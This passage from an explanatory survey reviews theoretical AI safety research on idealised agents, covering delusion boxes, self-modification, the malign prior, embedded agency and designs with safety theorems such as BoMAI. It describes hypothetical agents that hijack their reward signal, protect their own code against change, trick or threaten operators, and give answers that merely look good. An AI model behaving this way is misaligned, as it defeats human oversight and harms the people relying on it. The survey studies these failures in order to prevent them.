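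Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study takeover in its simplest form. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any incoming percept with another. They ask which of four AIXI-like agents would use it:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward as AIXI does, sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
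- An agent with a goal defined by its observations makes the box display the observations that count as success.
- An agent that maximises correct predictions makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- An agent that maximises what it learns about the world mostly leaves the box alone, because its own program can't teach it anything about the world.

The paper also calculates how sure the reinforcement-learning agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Suppose this probability is P and the average reward without the box is 0.8. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world that has no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this failure, but it still isn't safe, because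 its goal doesn't limit what it may do to people in order to learn.

In a second model, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The original agent can get full reward from the box as long as its code survives, so it should act just as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code would. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. Still, the survival result agrees with the keyboard example that once an agent controls the signal, it can gain only by protecting that control.

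### Rewriting its own goals

An agent that can edit its own code might also change its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that the agent tries to make high. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) models this by giving each action two parts. One affects the outside world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

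Suppose an agent's utility function counts clean rooms, and the agent could replace it with one that always returns the maximum. The agent would rate the replacement as perfect if it scored the future with whatever function it will have by then, but as terrible if it used its present function, because its later self would have no reason to clean. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes in this way, and makes only those that are strict improvements, will not modify its utility function at all.

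Preserving an agent's goal does not make the agent safe if the goal is wrong. AIXI's utility is the reward it receives, and an agent that preserves this goal perfectly would still take control of the keyboard. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would use the delusion box. Preventing takeover requires a different goal or a different source of information about the goal.

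### Reasoning beings inside the hypotheses

A second danger comes from the predictions themselves. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign": some of its hypotheses contain reasoning beings who have a motive to distort the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument, which has these steps:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe, because the prior penalises a program's length but not its running time. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take only a few bytes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe where intelligent beings evolve, together with a rule for reading data out of it.
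2. Some of these beings realise that their universe is simple, and therefore that it has weight wherever somebody predicts with the Solomonoff prior.
3. They simulate other universes, find one where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision, and arrange the readable part of their own universe to match that person's data.
4. Their program now fits the data, so updating doesn't remove it.
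5. When the decision comes, they change the output to steer it their way.

The 110-bit program that printed 01 five hundred times and then switched to ones did something similar, but its weight was too small to affect the prediction much. The beings' program matters only if its weight is comparable to that of the honest programs. An honest program that simulates our universe must also specify which camera in it produces the data, which takes many bits. The beings can save bits by targeting only the cases they care about. Xu guesses that they would target one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. Ignoring all the others multiplies their program's weight in the targeted cases by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits. The conclusion depends on these guesses.

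One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu replies that the switch needs no extra code, since it follows from choices the simulated beings make. A second objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a single simple universe might dominate, or that each group might act only occasionally, for a share of a large prize.

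A harder problem for the beings is that they can't observe which part of their universe the program prints, so they don't know where to write their message. Christiano answers that they can write it in many simple places at once. They only need to be right more often than a program happens to print what a randomly placed camera records. Another objection, raised in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. They might approximate it, but they would need to do so well enough to predict what its user will do.

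Wyeth (2025) moved from scepticism to partial agreement in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is making the predictions, so before it has any data, it gives real weight to the possibility that its observations come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. The beings' hypothesis has an advantage because they simulate only places where somebody is making decisions. Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The beings' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, though perhaps slowly. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

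Nobody has proved or refuted the argument, and some participants doubt that it matters much. Charlie Steiner, in the title of a 2022 post listed in amdemski's *malign prior arguments*, calls the prior malign but "not a big deal". A safety theorem would still have to rule the problem out, and the error bounds don't. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant points out that the total prediction error has a limit, which depends on the length of the best predictor. Another replies that a hostile hypothesis can predict perfectly for any length of time and then err when it matters. The reply is correct about the bound, which limits the total error but not when it occurs.

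### An agent outside its world

Wyeth's point about the missing computer applies to AIXI as a whole. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. It compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. The Cartesian boundary separates the agent from its environment, and only actions and percepts cross it. A real AGI would be an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

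The boundary between AIXI and its environment limits which hypotheses AIXI can consider. It can consider that all percepts might stop after a certain action, but not that a blow to its computer would make it choose badly from then on, because the equation assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step. AIXI also has no hypothesis that contains AIXI itself, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. This violates the realizability assumption, which is that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only when this assumption holds.

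The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They prove that in a very simple world, where each percept copies the action just before it, some sequences of actions make the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts fall towards zero. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to one fixes this, and the agent then learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is unknown whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The failure might also not occur in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

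Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that MIRI researchers developed in 2015, which uses a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program can itself consult the oracle. An ordinary halting oracle can't do this because, as in Turing's argument, a program could ask whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

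With such an oracle, researchers can define a reflective AIXI that is no more powerful than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2016 proof that some reflective oracles are limit computable to cover programs whose output isn't restricted to zeros and ones. An ordinary computer can therefore approach reflective AIXI by successive guesses. No one has shown the same for the exact version of AIXI.

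Wyeth and Hutter see one serious limitation. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat an opportunity to make itself smarter. It also still maximises the reward it receives, so in the keyboard example it would compare the same 90 with the same 80.

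## Agent designs that come with a safety theorem

AIXI seizes the keyboard because its definition gives it no reason not to. Between 2019 and 2024, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors published designs for agents that are defined differently, and proved safety theorems about them. Like AIXI, these agents learn by Bayesian updating, and in their general form they need far more computation than anyone has. They are the best evidence that a general agent can have a safety theorem. But each theorem rests on assumptions, and more computation makes only some of them true.

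### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode then ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining exchange. The next episode starts only when an operator has returned and the door has locked.

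BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. It can't affect anything outside while the door is shut, and the episode's rewards are already fixed once the door opens, so power over the outside world would not increase its reward. For example, if an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns 0.8 a step, it would lose 48 in reward and gain nothing by persuading the operator to leave after 40 steps.

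Each episode works as follows:

1. BoMAI finds the world model that its data make most probable.
2. It calculates how much it could expect to learn if a human mentor, who is not the operator, chose its actions for the whole episode. The more it could learn, the more likely it is to hand the episode over.
3. If it keeps the episode, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward according to its most probable world model.

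Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it calling the mentor falls to zero. The second result holds because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They expect BoMAI to become far better than any human, but present this as speculation.

The argument about the door shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from data. As with AIXI and the keyboard, two world models fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the computer. In the first, the reward is whatever the operator types, and in the second, it is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. If BoMAI believes the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

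Cohen and colleagues close this gap with an unusual prior over world models, each of which is a Turing machine with two memory tapes. During an episode the machine can use only the short tape, which has a limited number of cells. Between episodes it can also use an endless tape, but it can't output any rewards then. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of the short tape. With β = 0.1, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with 10²⁰ times less weight, other things being equal. A model in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world, and thereby the current rewards, has to keep track of both the room and the outside world during the episode. That should take more cells than keeping track of the room alone, which is enough for a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

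A world model is "benign" if its rewards for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have affected. The safety theorem is:

**As β → 0, the probability that BoMAI's top world model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀ tends to 1.**

The proof has three steps. First, Bayesian learning ensures that the top model eventually makes accurate predictions about the results of the actions BoMAI takes. Second, a small enough β makes it very likely that the top model eventually uses no more short-tape memory than the true model. Third, the Space Requirements Assumption states that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more short-tape memory than the true model. A sufficiently accurate model that uses no more than the true model must therefore be benign.

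The proof relies on idealised computation when BoMAI searches infinitely many Turing machines for the most probable one. Some of these machines eventually stop reading actions, and BoMAI's definition treats them as predicting a reward of 0 from then on. Identifying all such machines seems to require a halting oracle, as with AIXI, but a large enough finite computer could do the planning.

Sealing the room is a physical problem that unlimited computation doesn't solve. Cohen and colleagues sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think a large company could afford to build one.

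### How strong the assumption about memory is

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on the simpler claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked the neural-network agent with the least memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by the number of state variables.

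The widths ranged from 8 to 24 in tasks with two to four variables, and were 400 and 1,600 in two walking tasks with 24 variables each. The trend supports the claim only loosely, because one walking task needed four times the width of the other despite having the same number of variables. The tasks are also unrelated to each other, whereas the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room and its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say that the next step would be to test pairs of environments in which one contains the other, and that they found no data on such pairs.

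A trend couldn't show whether the assumption holds, because the assumption covers every accurate model that isn't benign, including models whose rewards match nothing recognisable in the real world. If even one such model were compact, the proof would fail.

The theorem also doesn't give a value for β. Choosing a very small β for safety also lowers the prior weight of the true model, because that model needs memory too. If it needs 1,000 cells, halving β cuts its prior weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on how often BoMAI calls its mentor, and this bound grows as the weight shrinks, so a safer setting may make BoMAI rely on its mentor for much longer.

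### What critics said about the sealed room

Cohen posted an early version of the design online, in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and paid prizes for the best objections. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment about simulated aliens that predict accurately, a form of the malign-prior problem.

Paul Christiano argued that the theorem was easier to prove than it looked. A world model loses weight whenever it wrongly predicts the result of something BoMAI does, so a false belief about tampering can mislead BoMAI only finitely many times, whatever the prior, provided nothing irreversible goes wrong first. Cohen replied that such a proof relies on trial and error, so BoMAI might have to try tampering to learn that it isn't worthwhile. He wanted the bad models to drop out without BoMAI testing them. Christiano answered that the theorem established something weaker. Cohen later replaced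 the prior in that version with the memory penalty, but the published theorem still covers only behavior in the limit, so Christiano's point still applies.

Christiano also objected that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a human instead of good answers. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end the rewards. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can only do tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room. The published paper argues that this kind of failure is not dangerous, because people can keep adjusting a system that has no goals outside the room. For example, they could ask it in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal.

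That reply overstates what the theorem guarantees. The specification is that BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world, which doesn't rule out harmful influence. A convincing drug design from BoMAI can kill people even if BoMAI doesn't care what happens after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues discuss a related case where BoMAI threatens the operator with some disaster outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is probably good advice to an operator, but it isn't part of the proof.

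### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts directly in the world, without the room. The agent maximises reward over its whole future, with later rewards counting for less. It relies for safety on pessimism and on a mentor who can choose an action when asked.

The agent selects its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. (This β is unrelated to the one in BoMAI.) It then rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and prefers the plan with the highest rating.

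Suppose model A has a probability of 0.93, model B has 0.05, and the others share the rest. A shortcut earns 0.9 according to A and 0 according to B, while the usual route earns 0.6 according to both. An agent that averages over its models takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, model A's probability is below β, so the pessimistic agent also considers B. It then rates the shortcut at 0 and takes the usual route. With β = 0.9, it would consider only A and take the shortcut.

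A pessimistic agent may never try anything new, so it needs the mentor. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the highest rating of any plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan is rated 0, the mentor chooses the action.

The safety theorem is about any event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of catastrophe:

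**P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)**

Here w is the prior weight of the true world model, and c is a constant that depends on E. The bound covers the agent's whole life, except for steps where the mentor chooses the action. The proof goes like this:

1. Take the true world model and make a doomsday copy, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.
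2. The agent's set of hypotheses contains the copy, because it contains every model within certain limits on time and memory, and the theorem applies only to events that a program can detect within those limits.
3. Until E happens, both models predict the same data. The copy's weight therefore remains the same fraction c of the true model's weight.
4. The true model's weight rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
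5. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always considers the doomsday copy, in which causing E earns nothing. It picks a plan with a positive rating, or calls the mentor if there is none.

Cohen and Hutter explain step 4 with a bet. The reciprocal of the true model's weight behaves like a price in a fair game. Nobody can expect to profit from a fair game, so the price can rise k-fold at most one time in k. If it did so more often, a gambler could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling only after such a rise.

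Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, but the designers have to choose β, and the right choice depends on E. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in a million. If prior weights fall with program length, as Solomonoff's do, an event that takes 100 extra bits to detect has a c of about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β must be below about 10⁻³³. The designers therefore need some idea of how long a definition of catastrophe would be, even though they don't need the definition itself. For w, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since the weight the true model has reached by then can serve as its starting weight.

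The same constant explains why the agent can still act. Every action is the first of its kind if it is described in enough detail, but a very detailed description has a tiny c, so its doomsday copy can fall outside the set the agent considers.

Seizing the keyboard is also an unprecedented event, so the theorem covers it if β is high enough. Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument. An agent that seriously considers both "the reward is what someone types" and "the reward is how satisfied the operators are" will evaluate taking the keyboard using the second model, which gives it a low value. They say this argument isn't conclusive.

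The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the mentor's workload tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. There is no theorem on how far it would surpass a human at harder tasks. The proofs also assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so that it doesn't keep meeting situations where every plan is rated 0.

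The agent needs less idealised computation than BoMAI. Its hypotheses can be, for example, all world models whose running time is polynomial in the number of steps. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's policy to any desired accuracy, so an unbounded Turing machine is enough.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the reward as well. Its system tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and asks the demonstrator when it isn't sure. Earlier theorems about imitation covered only environments that restart, so they didn't apply to a car that can't be replaced after a crash.

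The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives braking 0.7 and steering 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If any plausible model gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

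Under this rule, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the minimum probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's real probability of taking it. A false or even malicious model in the set can therefore only make the imitator ask more often. If the imitator asks with probability q, its total probability of any action is at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's.

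The main theorem extends this from single actions to whole histories. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. This holds for any event, so nobody has to specify which events are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking the demonstrator falls to zero. Without that result the theorem would be trivial, because a system that always asks is a perfect imitator.

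The test case is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent's taste, and a client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it queried the agent on about 4% of those steps. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test its assumption that the true model is in the imitator's set, because the set was designed to include it.

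The imitator is the least ambitious of these designs and assumes the least. It can be about as capable as the demonstrator, and it is only as safe as the demonstrator. Its hypotheses must include the demonstrator's policy, but it doesn't need a correct model of the world. If each hypothesis is a program that runs in linear time, the imitator is computable, so an unbounded Turing machine can run it.

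### A limit on the probability of harm

A few lines of code kept the 100-euro account within its limit by checking every payment. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, studies a similar check for harm in general. A separate system estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The proposed actions can come from any agent.

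The estimate comes from a set of theories about the world, each of which gives the action a probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0236. With a limit of 0.05, a system that uses the average allows the action. A cautious system blocks the action because it uses the highest probability of harm from any plausible theory, which is 0.2. If theory 3 is true, the actual probability of harm is more than eight times the average.

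The cautious estimate of harm only takes into account theories in the plausible set. The paper shows how to choose the set so that the true theory probably never leaves it, using the same fair-game argument as for the pessimistic agent. If the true theory starts with probability P, the chance that its probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. A system that keeps every theory with a probability above some α < δP therefore keeps the true one at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the true probability of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate for any action.

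In the example, suppose the three theories started out equally likely and δ is 0.1. Then δP is 1/30, and a system with α = 0.03 keeps all three. With probability at least 90%, the cautious estimate is never too low. The paper also proves a weaker bound that doesn't depend on α. This bound multiplies each theory's present probability by its probability of harm, then divides the largest product by δP. Here it gives 0.02 ÷ (1/30) = 0.6, which is valid but much less informative than 0.2.

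The same level of caution blocks more actions as the number of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a probability of one in ten million can be enough to block an action. The set may then always contain a theory that predicts disaster, in which case the system would block nearly every action.

The guarantee also covers only one action at a time. If each action has an independent 5% chance of causing harm, a hundred actions have a 99.4% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk of a million actions below 1%, the limit has to be about 10⁻⁸ per action. Every theory also has to contain a definition of harm, which the theorem takes as given. The calculation is simple arithmetic for a short list of theories, but for all computable theories it involves the same uncomputable sums as the Solomonoff prior.

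### The designs compared

| Design | What the theorem guarantees | When it takes effect | What the proof assumes | How capable the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The agent sees no benefit in influencing the outside world | After some unknown number of episodes | The true world and mentor are among the hypotheses; harmful models need more memory; the room is sealed and the computer intact | Eventually earns at least as much as its mentor |
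| Pessimistic agent | It probably never causes a given unprecedented event on its own | From the first step | The true world and mentor are among the hypotheses; a program can detect the event within set limits; β is close enough to 1 | Eventually at least matches its mentor, and sometimes does better |
| Imitator | Events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely | From the first step | The demonstrator's policy is among the hypotheses; the plausible set is wide enough | About as capable as the demonstrator |
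| Harm bound | The true probability of harm probably never exceeds the cautious estimate | From the first step | The true theory is among the hypotheses; α is small enough; the definition of harm is right | Any agent, minus the actions that the system blocks |

### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every row of the table includes a version of the realizability assumption. Suppose a household robot wants to mix two cleaning products, and the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. If none of the theories in the harm estimator includes this reaction, the probability of harm may be 0.001 under all of them, and the cautious estimate is then also 0.001. Taking the worst case over the theories helps only if at least one of them includes the danger. The robot can't detect the gap from past data, because it has never mixed the products. The pessimistic agent has the same problem, because its doomsday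 copy is a copy of the true world model, and the proof needs that model to be in the set.

Unlimited computation helps most with the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A designer with enough computation can include every computable world, and Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption innocuous for a set that large. But a larger set spreads the prior over more hypotheses, so the true one usually starts with less weight. The pessimistic agent then needs a β closer to 1, and the harm estimator needs a smaller α. Both become more cautious, which leaves more for the mentor to do.

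A larger set of hypotheses also doesn't help if the world contains something as powerful as the agent. A pessimistic agent that considers all polynomial-time worlds has to do more computation than any one of those worlds. If it meets a second agent of the same kind, the true world is in general too complex to be among its hypotheses, just as when two AIXI agents meet. Adding more complex worlds to the set makes both agents more complex too, so the problem remains. This is less of a problem for the imitator, because it only has to model the demonstrator. A human brain is finite, so a program could plausibly reproduce a person's choices.

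### Before the agent has learned

Even an agent with the truth among its hypotheses doesn't know at first which one is true. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, one that gives full reward forever and one that destroys the agent. In a second possible world, the buttons are swapped. The agent has no data that distinguishes the two worlds until it presses a button, so even with unlimited computation, every rule for choosing has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of them. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps like this rule out any general limit on how much an agent loses while it learns.

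BoMAI's theorem doesn't settle whether this phase is safe, because it puts no limit on i₀, the episode after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally, but don't prove, that BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, because the mentor can demonstrate the rule about the door in the first few episodes, while BoMAI never observes the outside world directly.

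In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained why letting the mentor control BoMAI until the danger had passed didn't fully work for the early version. After a long enough apprenticeship, BoMAI would be safe in the first episode it controlled. But its own behaviour would then take it into situations the mentor had never shown it, where its world model might be wrong for a while. A longer apprenticeship would only postpone this period. Cohen couldn't think of a world model that would be both plausible and dangerous at that stage, but he didn't put much weight on this, because he had taken months to notice the memory cell problem.

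The other three theorems hold from the first step, because these systems ask a mentor or refuse to act when they don't know enough. The systems that ask leave the button problem to the mentor, who has to know which button is safe. The harm estimator has no mentor, so it may block almost every worthwhile action at the beginning, when many theories are still plausible.

The pessimistic agent's mentor must also remain available indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that BoMAI's owners could dismiss its mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but if the pessimistic agent's owners did the same, the theorem would no longer apply. If every available plan leads to disaster in some world model that the agent considers plausible, its only safe option is to call the mentor. This may happen for the first time after years in which the agent has hardly asked for help.

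## Stating formally what safe means

The harm estimator computed its answer in three lines of arithmetic, but someone first had to define harm. Every safety theorem likewise needs someone to specify φ. A more powerful search may just find more systems that satisfy φ in unwanted ways, like the lift that never moves. To solve this problem, unlimited computation would have to supply φ itself.

### Learning values from behaviour

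Instead of writing φ by hand, designers could have a machine infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how far this could go in the best case. It assumes that the machine knows exactly how the world responds and knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't teach it anything about the person and more computation can't improve its predictions.

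The machine then has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is their policy.

Suppose a man drinks tea at breakfast and smokes whenever somebody offers him a cigarette. At least four pairs fit him:

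| Planner | Reward function | What helping him would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Supply tea and cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Take both away |
| Indifferent: produces his policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
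| Sensible about tea, but gives in to cravings | Positive for tea, negative for smoking | Supply tea and help him stop smoking |

All four pairs predict the same actions. It doesn't help if he says he wants to stop, because talking is also behaviour, and the first three pairs account for it in the same way as the smoking. In fact, every reward function fits his behaviour when paired with the right planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce his policy anyway.

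The machine also can't rule out a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others which implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some candidate reward function. This is because R and −R are both candidates. Suppose the best policy scores 10 under R and the worst scores −10. A policy that scores 6 under R loses 4 compared with the best. Under −R it scores −6 and the best policy scores 10, so it loses 16. The two losses add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them is always at least 10, which is half the largest possible loss.

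### Why simplicity doesn't help

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest theory when many fit the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of its shortest program (its Kolmogorov complexity).

No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R produces the policy. The first three pairs in the table can't be much more complex than the policy, because each consists of the policy and a few lines of code. If the policy takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, all three are within a few hundred bits of the minimum. This holds even if the shortest program for the man's behaviour simulates his real wishes and cravings, because the three pairs can include a copy of that program.

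The fourth pair probably takes more bits, since it also has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how bad they are. To show how much detail this needs, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and change their minds when the questions come in a different order. This argument does not prove the claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture.

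The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. From any pair that fits, a programmer can make another by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, which takes only a few extra bits. So even if the right pair were the simplest, a pair that gave the person exactly the opposite wishes would be almost as simple.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest code, but only by already knowing which pair is right. Penalising long running times doesn't change the results much. Finding the simplest pair can require a halting oracle, but even with one there would be no good reason to choose the fourth pair over the first three.

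### What would break the tie

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which wishes are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of their choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. This rules out the anti-rational planner. But a machine that assumes this would interpret a mistake that somebody makes every day as a preference, so it would conclude that the man wants to smoke. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people derive many of their values rationally from other values, so a machine could infer values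 that a person never gets to act on. The machine would still have to assume that human values have this structure.

The machine could also examine the person's internal reasoning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, the machine could tell from her code whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances, but only if it knew what each variable stood for. With enough computation, a machine could simulate every cell in Alice's brain, but it would still need to know what the cells' activity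 represents.

A designer can therefore avoid the result by adding assumptions, and may need only a few. Since no observation can confirm these assumptions, they belong to the trusted base of any safety theorem that uses them.

Even the right reward function wouldn't make an agent safe. Suppose the man's life scores 60 by his own true reward function and would score 100 if he always planned perfectly. An agent that maximises this function gains 40 points by taking over his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this problem and note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

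### Asking what a person would conclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives what Christiano believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

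*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction. The designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment where it spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function U is whatever function that brain comes up with. The definition is like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but refers to a number far too large to find by counting.

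This avoids having to split behaviour into a planner and a reward, because the person states the answer. It instead assumes that a person's considered judgement is what matters. That is still a normative assumption, but many people would accept it more easily than the claim that the smoker wants to smoke.

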